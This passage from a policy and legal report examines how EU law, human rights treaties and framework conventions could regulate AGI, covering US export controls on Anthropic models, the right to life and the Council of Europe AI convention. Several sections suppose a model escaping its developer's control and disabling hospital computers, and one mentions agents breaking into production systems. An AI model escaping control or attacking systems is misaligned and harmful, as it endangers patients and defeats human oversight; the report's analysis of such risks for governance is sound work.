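By 26 June the US government was allowing some trusted US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day. Europeans had therefore lost both models for almost three weeks. In exchange for the US lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and work with it on standards and releases for these and future models. Anthropic made these commitments to the US government,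 although Europeans would use the models too.

The Commission could do little but complain. Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Export controls also delayed the EU's own safety work, forcing it to wait months to test Mythos. An EU official, speaking anonymously, admitted that this could happen again. The AI Act gives the Commission a legal right to examine models on the EU market, but that right is of little use if a US order stops the developer from giving foreigners access.

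European researchers disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with the US on models like these and should secure access to them through contracts, investment in data centres and credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen noted that Europe lacked the large data centres and electricity generation needed, and that Mistral, the leading French developer, had fallen far behind.

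A European model would come under the AI Act once it was on the EU market, and US authorities could not so easily order it switched off. But it would not bring American training runs under EU control. If it competed at the frontier, regulators would also have one more developer to worry about.

The US government can also put pressure on the Commission directly. After the fine against Google, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission has to weigh the risk of tariffs or another export order against the benefit of enforcing the AI Act against a US company. Before enforcement began, Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI argued that the first three to six months would probably shape how the Act was enforced for years. In the first two and a half months, the Commission asked many questions but imposed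 no penalties.

### Risse's three conditions

Risse offers a more general explanation of why the EU's position is weak. He argues that AI regulation serves human rights only if a government can in practice enforce rules on the main developers, has technological power within its jurisdiction, and has a real commitment to rights that limits both the state and the market. In his view, each of the three main regulatory powers meets at most two of these conditions.

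| | Ability to enforce rules | Technological power | Commitment to rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Strong | Significant | Missing, because party control comes first |
| United States | Weak and fragmented | The greatest | Serious deficits |
| European Union | Partial | Limited | The strongest of the three |

He calls this a trilemma, although he accepts that one government could in principle have all three. Other countries, however, do have to choose which of these imperfect models to follow. He advises the EU to invest heavily in computing power and in its own AI models. Otherwise, he thinks, its rules will govern only the margins of the technology.

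The Fable 5 order complicates the American row because it shows that a government can have great power over developers without governing them by rules that anyone can check. The US government made a leading developer comply within hours, but no public law specified when it could act or what evidence it needed.

Risse's claim that a regulator needs technological power also seems too strong as a general rule. Countries often regulate imports they could not make themselves. Singapore, which builds no airliners, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, a day before the United States did. The grounding worked because it protected everyone flying in and out of Singapore. But a country that banned an AGI system could still be harmed if the system caused an accident abroad. This makes Risse's condition more convincing for AGI than for most technologies, but the reason has more to do with borders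 than with rights.

### Insufficient but not useless

The evidence suggests that EU rules are insufficient for AGI. One plausible route to serious harm that the rules don't cover is enough to show this. For example, suppose a US company trains a model in Texas, uses it only for its own research there, and never offers it in Europe. The model then escapes and disables hospital computers in several EU countries.

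If the four lawmakers are right, the company never had any duties under the Act. If Regnier is right, the Commission could act once the loss of control affected the internal market, but by then the hospitals would already be in trouble. Even on the Commission's reading, the Act would not have required anyone to check the model beforehand, and the Commission would have to collect any fine from a company with no European sales.

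To show that the rules are useless, one would have to show that developers would behave the same way without them. The Act has already made companies give regulators information, although the Commission declines to say what the regulators learned. A developer that wants to sell a model in Europe also has to assess the model's systemic risks, and the results apply to the same model everywhere. Many serious risks, such as criminals using a chatbot to plan cyberattacks, come from models that are on sale. The sceptics' best point is that several developers were running safety tests before the Act required them, so nobody knows how much of the present testing is due to the law.

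The EU could close part of the gap by itself by amending the Act to require any company selling a model in Europe to also assess the risks of its unreleased models, wherever it uses them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would then have to choose between complying and leaving a market of 450 million people. The US government would almost certainly object, and the Commission would struggle to check what happened inside a data centre in Texas. The amendment would also not cover a developer with no European customers or a secret government project. In those cases, only the state where the work takes place could reliably enforce a rule.

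## What human rights law already requires of states

The United States has no federal statute that regulates the most capable models as the AI Act does. But it and most other countries have promised by treaty to protect human life. Some lawyers think this promise already obliges governments to regulate AI that could kill people on a large scale. If they are right, a global duty to regulate AGI already exists but lacks a means of enforcement.

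### How human rights treaties work

Under Article 2 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), each of the treaty's 175 parties undertakes "to respect and to ensure" the rights it contains. Respecting a right means not violating it, so soldiers must not shoot peaceful protesters. Ensuring a right means taking active steps to protect it, including against private wrongdoers. Lawyers call these duties to act positive obligations. A government that knows a private factory is poisoning a town's water and does nothing fails to ensure the right to life. The Covenant binds only states, so neither the factory's owner nor an AI company could breach it.

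Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life and forbids arbitrary killing. Article 4 lets states suspend some rights in a national emergency, but not this one. Unlike the AI Act, the right to life has no exemption for defence or national security, so a government running a secret AGI project would still have to protect life.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, explains what Article 6 requires. The Committee, a group of 18 independent experts who monitor compliance with the Covenant, considers that states must protect people from "reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private companies, and that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. States must take reasonable protective measures, but not ones that would burden them disproportionately. General comments are not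 binding, although the International Court of Justice gives the Committee's interpretations great weight.

The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 36, on the right to life, does not mention AGI. Its closest passage is about autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment. The Committee thinks states should not develop and operate these weapons without first establishing that their use complies with the right to life. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the weapon, but the Committee has not extended the idea to civilian AI.

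### The argument for a duty to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states must regulate AI that may threaten human existence. Their argument has six steps:

1. AI that is more capable than people could cause human extinction if people lost control of it and its goals conflicted with theirs. Experts disagree about how likely this is.
2. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious or irreversible damage.
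3. This principle comes from environmental law, but it now extends to public health and to potentially dangerous technologies.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to life, whether these come from companies, natural disasters or a machine that nobody controls.
5. Human rights bodies have begun to include precaution in that obligation.
6. States must therefore regulate AI without waiting for proof that it is dangerous.

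They chose human rights law partly because several courts and committees already hear complaints about the right to life, while it would be hard to find an international court with the power to rule on precaution and AI in general.

### Whether the threat is foreseeable

The European Court of Human Rights set a strict test in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil and killed the boy's father. A state breaches its duty to protect life if it knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people and did not take reasonable steps. The risk of extinction from AGI would probably not meet that test, because it threatens everyone rather than particular people and experts dispute how near it is.

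Druzin and colleagues consider the test too narrow for threats to society at large. They cite later judgments on dangerous activities, including *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, which concerned a methane explosion that killed 39 people at an Istanbul rubbish tip in 1993. But experts had warned the authorities about the tip two years earlier. The dangers of methane were also well known, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of how an AGI would behave.

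A closer comparison for a remote catastrophe is *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), in which people living near a nuclear power station wanted a court to review its new operating licence. They lost because they had not shown that the station exposed them to a danger that was serious, specific and, above all, imminent. People who brought a similar claim about AGI would face the same objection.

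The Human Rights Committee is more flexible about how imminent a threat must be. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), it considered a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders about sea-level rise that could make their islands uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. Druzin and colleagues cite the case to show that a threat need not be imminent. However, the islanders lost their right-to-life claim, partly because the Committee's majority thought Australia still had time to protect them. They won on their rights to family life, home and culture.

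Governments would have less time if AGI came as soon as some developers expect. They have also been warned, since AI agents have already broken into a company's production systems and the UN's scientific panel has explained how people could lose control of more capable ones. A government could hardly claim in 2027 that nobody had foreseen an agent disabling a hospital's computers. Extinction is much harder to foresee in the legal sense. Druzin and colleagues chose extinction, the gravest threat, but a complaint about a smaller threat would have a better chance of succeeding and could lead to many of the same rules.

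### Whether precaution is already law

The precautionary principle appears in many environmental treaties. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making it part of customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as binding, even without a treaty. In 2024 the tribunal said that states must apply a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases.

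The precautionary principle has less legal support outside environmental law. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as a general rule. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge both in their footnotes but rely on others who see a wider role for the principle.

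*General comment No. 36* mentions the precautionary approach only in its paragraph on the environment, and merely asks states to "pay due regard" to it. A meeting record of the UN Human Rights Committee shows a member supporting a change from "take due note of" to "have due regard for". If the Committee chose its words this carefully for climate change, it probably did not mean to create a general duty of precaution for every technology.

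The legal support for allowing states to take precautions is stronger than the support for requiring them to. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has accepted that a government may in good faith base health measures on the views of a respected minority of scientists. If the EU restricted an American AI model and the United States challenged the restriction under trade law, the EU could use this argument. But the argument can't be used to make an unwilling government regulate.

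Critics also object that regulating AI could cost lives. Suppose AGI would prevent a million deaths a year and a safety rule delayed it by one year. With a world population of 8 billion, the rule would save as many lives as it cost, on average, if it reduced the probability of extinction by:

1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

Nobody can show that a particular rule would meet this requirement, modest as it seems, and a bad rule might increase the risk by moving AGI development to a less careful country. Druzin and colleagues reply that the test in international law is whether precautions are cost-effective, which is different from weighing all their costs against all their benefits. They cite Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, who accepts a large margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability.

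The argument may not need precaution as a separate principle. Due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, already takes account of how severe the harm could be. The Law of the Sea tribunal held in 2011 that this duty can apply where the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". That ruling concerned seabed mining, but a similar standard would suit AI.

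### People in other countries

Article 2 of the Covenant covers people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The US government has long held that a person must meet both conditions. A hospital patient in Marseille meets neither, so on this reading the United States would have no obligations to them under the Covenant if an American AI model attacked the hospital.

The Human Rights Committee thinks either condition is enough. It also extends a state's obligations to people abroad whose right to life is affected by the state's activities in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner", and it expects states to regulate companies on their territory accordingly. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) says this arguably goes beyond the usual test, which requires a state to have power or effective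 control over the person. The Committee requires only control over the person's enjoyment of the right.

Regional courts disagree about when a state is responsible for harm abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant environmental damage abroad if it has effective control over the activity that causes it. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), six young people from Portugal complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the greenhouse gas emissions of Portugal and 32 other countries. The court held that the other 32 countries had no jurisdiction over the applicants. If it took the same approach to AI, the patient in Marseille could not bring a case against Germany over a model trained in Berlin.

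Even the Committee's test would leave room for dispute about what counts as direct. If a model escaped from a data centre in Texas and attacked the hospital without human instruction, no other person's decision would come between the developer's failure and the harm. If a criminal in a third country stole the model and used it against the hospital, the link would be weaker.

France would have another option under customary law. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. The claim would belong to France, so France would not have to show that the patient was under American jurisdiction. But it would have to prove that the US government knew of the danger, which would be difficult if the developer had kept its model secret. France would also need a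 court with jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

### What reasonable regulation would involve

The European Court of Human Rights requires states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, and to make those in charge take practical measures to protect people. States must also keep assessing the risks and, if something goes wrong, investigate and hold those at fault accountable. Each state chooses its own methods within these limits.

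The AI Act would probably satisfy much of this for models on the European market, even though it does not require a licence. EU governments would find it harder to defend the lack of any clear check on models that companies train and use only internally. The US government could point to the voluntary White House accord, but a court that expected states to require safety measures would probably not accept it.

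Druzin and colleagues leave the exact form of regulation to others, but they suggest that governments should keep an AI product off the market until its adverse effects, including any threat to human existence, are fully understood. No developer of a leading model could meet that standard today, so it would amount to a ban on sales. The International Court of Justice also found in the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010 that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty at issue. A condition for market access would still not stop a developer from running a dangerous model internally.

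Existing law therefore provides a sound basis for a general duty on states to take reasonable steps against foreseeable deaths from AI. It would be reasonable to extend that law to require states to prevent extinction by regulating before the risk is proven, but no international court or committee has done so.

### What the climate cases add

Climate change is the nearest precedent because it also threatens many people in the future and no single state can prevent it. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained to the European Court of Human Rights that weak climate policies exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The court found that Switzerland had violated their right to respect for private and family life, which it read as including protection from the serious effects of climate change. It did not decide whether the right to life applied.

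Two parts of the judgment would help a similar complaint about AI. Four women who also complained as individuals failed to show that they were exceptionally exposed, but the court let the association bring the case on behalf of its members. An association could therefore complain about a danger that everyone shares. The court also rejected the argument that one country's emissions make little difference. It found it sufficient that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing the harm.

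The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) answered a UN General Assembly request that expressly covered effects on future generations. The court held unanimously that states must prevent significant damage to the environment and "cooperate in good faith", as UNRIC's *Climate* summarises. It rejected the argument of some high-emitting countries that the climate treaties took precedence over other law in defining their obligations, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025). By analogy, states could have duties concerning AGI before anyone negotiates a treaty on it.

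The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains that states owe the whole international community a duty to prevent significant cross-border harm. A country could therefore object to a breach before suffering any special damage. But the court's climate opinion is not binding, and China Daily reports that the court made consequences for a breach depend on a causal link between the wrongful act and the injury.

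The analogy with AI is weakest when it comes to measurement. For a two-in-three chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, the world could emit about 400 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards. Switzerland has about 0.11% of the world's population, so an equal share per person would be:

400 billion × 0.0011 = 0.44 billion tonnes

People can disagree about how to divide the global carbon budget among countries, but a court can compare any share with a country's actual emissions and plans. The European Court of Human Rights criticised Switzerland for not setting a national carbon budget and for missing its earlier emissions targets. AI has no equivalent figure, because nobody knows how much training compute the world can safely use, let alone how much each country should have.

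The evidence about AGI is also less conclusive, and today's debate is closer to the climate debate of 1991 than to that of 2024. Druzin and colleagues quote Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador to the UN, who said in 1991 of waiting for conclusive proof of climate change, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." States adopted a framework treaty on climate change a year later, but the European Court took another 32 years to rule against Switzerland. If AGI arrives within a decade, litigation that slow would come too late.

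Climate damage also builds up gradually, so a court can order a government to do better next year. After a loss of control over AGI, governments might not get a second chance. But the small number of leading developers would make AI easier to regulate than emissions, which come from billions of people.

### Whether human rights rule out AGI itself

Tzimas (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, goes much further than Druzin and colleagues. He argues that human rights "cannot legitimize" AGI or superintelligence at all. Part of his argument is that if such systems pose a medium or high risk of turning against people, human rights oblige states to stop the research at least "one step" before it reaches that level.

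The other part of his argument would apply even if the systems were friendly. He says existing law assumes that humans are the most intelligent beings and that their welfare is the law's ultimate goal. An equal or superior intelligence would end that arrangement and require a new foundation for law. He concludes that human rights can't legitimise AGI, because no legal system can legitimise the destruction of its own foundations.

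The argument is weak because it treats human intelligence and human welfare as parts of the same foundation for rights. The Covenant's preamble derives rights from "the inherent dignity of the human person", which doesn't depend on intelligence. A newborn has the same right to life as a Nobel laureate. People don't lose rights because other people are more intelligent, so it is hard to see why they would lose them because a machine was. A more intelligent machine could threaten people's rights in practice, but that is a concern about safety.

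Refusing to legitimise a technology is also different from prohibiting it. International law does not generally require states to prove that a new technology is legitimate before they allow it, so a ban would need its own rule. Governments could object that another UN covenant recognises everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress. The ban would also need a definition of AGI. Google DeepMind's scale already included the chatbots of 2023 as an early form, so a ban based on that scale would have had to stop the research years ago.

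Tzimas recognises that AGI's benefits are difficult to balance against its dangers. If the risk were low or nonexistent, he would leave the matter mainly to scientists and politicians, with safeguards for human rights. He also wants developers to train AI systems on human rights law, and describes a possible legal order in which humans and superintelligent systems both have rights. These concessions fit the safety argument much better than the claim that even friendly AGI would be illegitimate.

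A narrower version of his argument is more convincing. Article 1 of the Covenant gives peoples the right to "freely determine their political status", and Article 25 gives citizens the right to take part in public affairs. An AGI that governed people who could not remove it would violate both, however well it treated them. This would justify limits on giving AI systems political power without forbidding research on them.

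### Who could enforce these duties

The European Court's judgments bind the 46 members of the Council of Europe, but a government can still delay complying. In June 2024 the Swiss parliament declared that Switzerland was already doing enough and saw no reason to act further on the climate judgment. A committee of ministers from the member states supervises compliance, mainly through political pressure. Neither the United States nor China is subject to the court.

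The Human Rights Committee can consider complaints from individuals, but only against states that have accepted a separate protocol to the Covenant, which the United States and China have not. The Committee's decisions, called "views", are not binding in the way a court judgment is, although states are supposed to take them seriously. Every party to the Covenant must report regularly on its compliance, so the Committee could ask the US government what it is doing about AGI and publish its criticism.

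The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 with a declaration that its main articles are not self-executing, so people cannot enforce them in American courts without an implementing statute. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2004. Anyone asking a judge to order AI regulation would therefore need to rely on a different law.

China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so its only obligation under the treaty is not to defeat its purpose. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life also binds every state as customary law. Even if they are right, that would not give individuals anywhere to take a complaint against China.

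These limits are serious because most leading developers are in those two countries. Litigation would work better against European governments, for example over their failure to protect hospitals from foreign AI systems. A successful case could save lives, but it would do little to make the systems safer.

### Companies and the General Assembly

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to companies directly. Under them, companies should avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses, address any that occur, and try to prevent those linked to their operations. For an AGI developer, this would reasonably include checking for dangers to the public before training or internal use, well before a sale. But the principles are not legally binding, so each company decides how far to follow them. Governments can turn them into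 law. Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to publish and carry out plans for preventing serious human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains.

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, without a vote. The United States drafted it, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. It calls on states and others not to use AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. It covers a system's whole life, from before design to decommissioning, which is a longer period than the main duties in the AI Act cover. However, it applies only to non-military AI and is not binding. It is mainly useful as evidence that the United States and China could agree in principle that human rights apply to AI. Because it set no agreed tests or limits, neither government had to change what its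 developers were doing.

### Human rights law and the six questions

1. The Covenant binds the states that have ratified it. The Guiding Principles address companies, and the 2024 resolution is mainly for governments, but neither is binding.
2. The right to life can apply at any stage, including training and internal use, once a threat to life is reasonably foreseeable.
3. States must take reasonable measures to protect life, including from private companies. No human rights body has yet specified what this requires for AGI.
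4. The Human Rights Committee reviews states' reports and hears complaints against states that allow them. Regional courts can examine the evidence in a case, but they have no standing power to inspect AI developers.
5. A state that breaches its obligations may face criticism, a binding judgment in some regions, or an order to compensate victims. The developer faces penalties only under national law.
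6. The United States has ratified the Covenant but does not let people enforce it directly in its courts. China has only signed it. Both supported the 2024 resolution.

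## Framework conventions on AI

Human rights law obliges states to protect life, but no court or committee has settled what that requires for AGI. States have often closed such gaps in stages, starting with a framework convention. This is a treaty that sets goals and general duties and creates institutions. Precise limits come later, in separate treaties called protocols. The main institution is usually a conference of the parties, where member states meet regularly to review progress and negotiate protocols. Each protocol must be ratified separately, so a state can join the convention and still refuse the limits.

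### Ozone and climate

This method worked quickly for the ozone layer. In March 1985 states adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and "appropriate measures" but set no limit on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that scientists suspected of destroying ozone. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It entered into force in January 1989, less than four years after states adopted the convention.

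The climate treaties took more than three times as long. States adopted the UN climate convention in May 1992 and its Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets for industrialised countries, in December 1997. The protocol did not enter into force until February 2005.

Part of the delay came from a rule about who had to join. Kyoto needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36.1%, signed but never ratified. That left the other industrialised countries with these shares:

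- with Russia: 100 − 36.1 = 63.9%
- without Russia: 63.9 − 17.4 = 46.5%

Russia could therefore block the Kyoto Protocol by itself, and did not ratify it until November 2004. The Montreal Protocol had a similar rule, which required ratification by countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the substances it controlled. It still entered into force within 16 months, partly because the US government had pressed for it.

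CFCs were also much easier to give up than fossil fuels. Fairly few chemical companies made them, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. In May 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which made the danger harder to dismiss. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the protocol, so a producer that stayed out would lose customers. The parties could tighten the limits by vote, without new ratifications, and in 1992 they voted to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 1996, earlier than planned.

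For now, climate change is a closer comparison for AGI than ozone depletion is. The AI industry does resemble the CFC industry in that only a few companies can train the most capable models, and governments know who they are. But DuPont could replace CFCs with another product, whereas the abilities that would make an AGI dangerous are largely the ones customers would pay for. The politics are also closer to those of climate change, because the US government, which led on ozone, now opposes international regulation of AI. An AI protocol could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade rule by withholding advanced chips from countries that stayed out, but this would be unlikely to work without the United States, whose companies design most of these chips. A bad enough accident might change American policy.

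If states negotiated an AI convention in two years and adopted it in September 2028, its first binding limits would take effect in 2032 at the pace of the ozone treaties, or in 2041 at the pace of the climate treaties.

### What the Council of Europe's convention requires

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a framework convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. It aims to make everything people do with an AI system, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its definition of an AI system does not name AGI but is broad enough to include it (Council of Europe, 2024).

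A party must put seven principles into effect: human dignity and autonomy, equality, privacy, transparency and oversight, accountability, reliability, and safe innovation.

The duties apply, for example, when a ministry uses software to flag people for possible benefit fraud. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, explains that people whose rights such a system significantly affects must be able to obtain information about it and challenge its decisions before a competent authority. People must also be told when they are dealing with an AI system. The state must make sure that someone keeps assessing and reducing the risks, and its authorities should be able to ban or suspend particular uses.

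These remedies suit a system that makes decisions about identifiable people. They would do little against an AGI that escaped from its developer, because no one would know whom to notify and an appeal could not undo the damage. The duty to assess risk is more relevant to AGI, but the convention has nothing like the capability tiers in the EU's Code of Practice.

To help with the assessments, the Council of Europe and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, developed a voluntary method called HUDERIA, short for Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment. Assessors study the setting in which a system will operate, consult the people it may affect, rate how severe and how probable each harm is, and plan how to reduce it. They repeat the exercise as the system changes. Any country can use HUDERIA, even if it has not signed the convention. In June 2025, about 100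 people from 30 countries took a training course on the method.

The consultation is a strength when the affected people are, for example, benefit claimants in one city, but AGI could be used almost anywhere and affect almost anyone. Assessors would also have to estimate the probability of a loss of control, on which experts disagree enormously. Hoxtell adds that such a flexible method may give inconsistent results across countries.

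A state may be able to join without changing anything domestically. Many of the convention's articles require it to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the convention confirms that existing laws can be enough, as can guidance and other non-binding measures. The report also states that the convention creates no new human rights obligations. It is meant to help states apply the ones they already have.

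### The choice over private companies

The convention is weakest on private companies, which develop most of the leading models. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. The state declares whether it will apply the convention's principles and duties to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time.

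According to Hoxtell, who interviewed people involved in the negotiations, the EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state chose to exempt them. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, would accept binding rules only on public-sector use of AI, because Congress had not passed a law allowing the Biden administration to regulate companies more widely. The American position largely prevailed, but the European Commission secured the requirement that states declare what they will do about companies.

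Companies including Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part in the process. Corporate attendance at the full meetings dropped considerably after July 2023, when a consolidated draft came out. US companies did not expect the treaty itself to lead to new rules for them.

The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* argues the opposite, that the treaty does regulate the private sector, because a state has to choose one option or the other. States do have that duty, but what a company must do still depends on its government's choice, and the treaty does not define "appropriate". The Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly saw this weakness and called on member states to recognise, when they ratify, that the treaty applies fully to private actors, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

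The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three declarations. Norway and the EU will apply the convention's principles and duties to companies, while Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will do this through the AI Act, for companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU. The convention therefore adds little to the law that a developer selling in Europe already has to follow.

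### Security and research

A state does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still comply with international law. National defence falls outside the convention. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security exclusion a "blanket exemption" and notes that it does not depend on who carries out the activity. A private laboratory working for an intelligence service could therefore be exempt.

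The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security. According to Hoxtell, American officials thought this would keep out governments such as China's, which would have to accept limits on their security services to join. The EU could not agree, because its member states had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act and had given the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty.

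The convention also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing has "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". The AI Act has no such exception. A cyber evaluation whose agents might reach the internet could plausibly fall under the convention's exception before anything went wrong. A model that a company gives to its own engineers might also count as available for use, which would bring some internal use under the convention.

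Treaties that the EU concludes bind its institutions, and its courts try to interpret EU legislation consistently with them. Once the convention is in force, the Commission could cite it to support its view that the AI Act applies when a model escapes from a test. No court has considered this argument, and a developer could reply that the EU's declaration covers only companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU.

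### Whether it would bind a developer of AGI

If a US company trained a model in Texas, used it only for its own research, and then lost control of it, the convention would place no duty on the company unless the United States ratified the convention and gave it effect in national law.

Even then, the US government could choose "other appropriate measures" and point to the voluntary White House accord. Other parties might say this was not enough, but the convention has no court to settle the dispute. If the company built its model for the US armed forces, the convention would not apply.

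The result would be somewhat better if the company moved to Oslo and Norway ratified the convention, because the Norwegian government would then have to apply the convention's principles to the company. Norwegian law would still have to turn a principle such as reliability into rules an engineer could follow. The convention therefore binds no private developer of AGI today. After it enters into force, it will affect developers only as far as their own governments decide.

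### Signatures without ratifications

The convention can't enter into force until at least three months after its fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from members of the Council of Europe. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). It is therefore not in force in December 2026.

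The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, and none of its 27 member states has signed separately, so the four missing ratifications will probably have to come from the other 20 signatories. A Council of Europe leaflet counts all members of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU's signature.

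Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Signing improves a government's reputation and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but does not by itself force it to make detailed changes at home. Portfolio suggests that some governments may be slow to ratify because the process requires parliamentary votes and legal checks, and others because they are wary of a conference that would monitor them.

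The EU took 20 months from signature to ratification, even though it already had the AI Act. A country that had to write new legislation first would probably need longer.

The AI convention's slow start does not mean it has failed. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime needed the same number of ratifications and took 31 months to enter into force after it opened for signature in November 2001. It now has more than 75 parties, including the United States. If four more countries ratified the AI convention by the end of December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027, almost exactly 31 months after it opened for signature.

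### The Global Public Policy Institute's assessment

In his November 2025 report for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin, Hoxtell says he thinks the convention's general principles could help it last, because they don't depend on any particular technology. But he expects the exemptions for companies and national security to limit its effect. GPPi's December policy brief, *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, adds that the convention has no clearly defined way to monitor whether states comply.

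The conference of the parties would have to design one. It could also interpret the convention, issue guidance and adopt protocols, but it will exist only once the convention is in force. The first states to ratify will decide how the conference works. According to GPPi, they face a dilemma, because strict reporting requirements would make the convention more effective but might deter other states from joining.

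GPPi considers it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify the convention under President Trump, and warns that others may follow its example. China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations. When the institute republished its brief in March 2026, it still called five ratifications likely. That may prove right, but five small countries could bring the convention into force even if none of them is a leading AI developer.

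### Proposals for something wider

A UN convention could include the countries that the Council of Europe's process left out. On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he named three dangers: loss of control over autonomous systems, their misuse to build weapons of mass destruction, and widespread political and economic disruption.

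Balakrishnan wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong. He also thought the world might need a new institution with some of the functions of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology. He did not ask for a pause, because he thought it was too late for one, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

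In his speech, he invited discussion of a treaty but did not present a draft. President Erdoğan of Turkey also called for a common legal framework. More than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, calling for binding international oversight of the most capable models. Singapore joined it. This suggests that other governments would consider the Singaporean proposal, though supporting oversight in general does not commit them to this convention.

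Legal scholars and others in Germany drafted the Munich Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights, and the draft went out for public consultation in October 2024. It would make developers accountable, tighten data protection, and prohibit some uses of AI, including mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Those two bans would cover security services and armies, which the Council of Europe left alone, so the draft is stricter and harder for governments to accept. No government is known to have adopted it as its own proposal. The draft addresses present abuses better than it addresses AGI, because banning particular uses does not stop a company from building a system it can't control.

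Jerome Glenn, who leads a network of futurists called the Millennium Project, proposes a treaty specifically for AGI. He chaired a report on the subject for a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. In the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he calls for a session of the General Assembly on AGI to discuss four things:

- a global observatory that would track progress towards AGI and give early warnings
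- an international system for certifying that an AGI is secure and trustworthy
- a UN framework convention with shared objectives and flexible protocols
- a study of whether the UN should have an agency for AGI.

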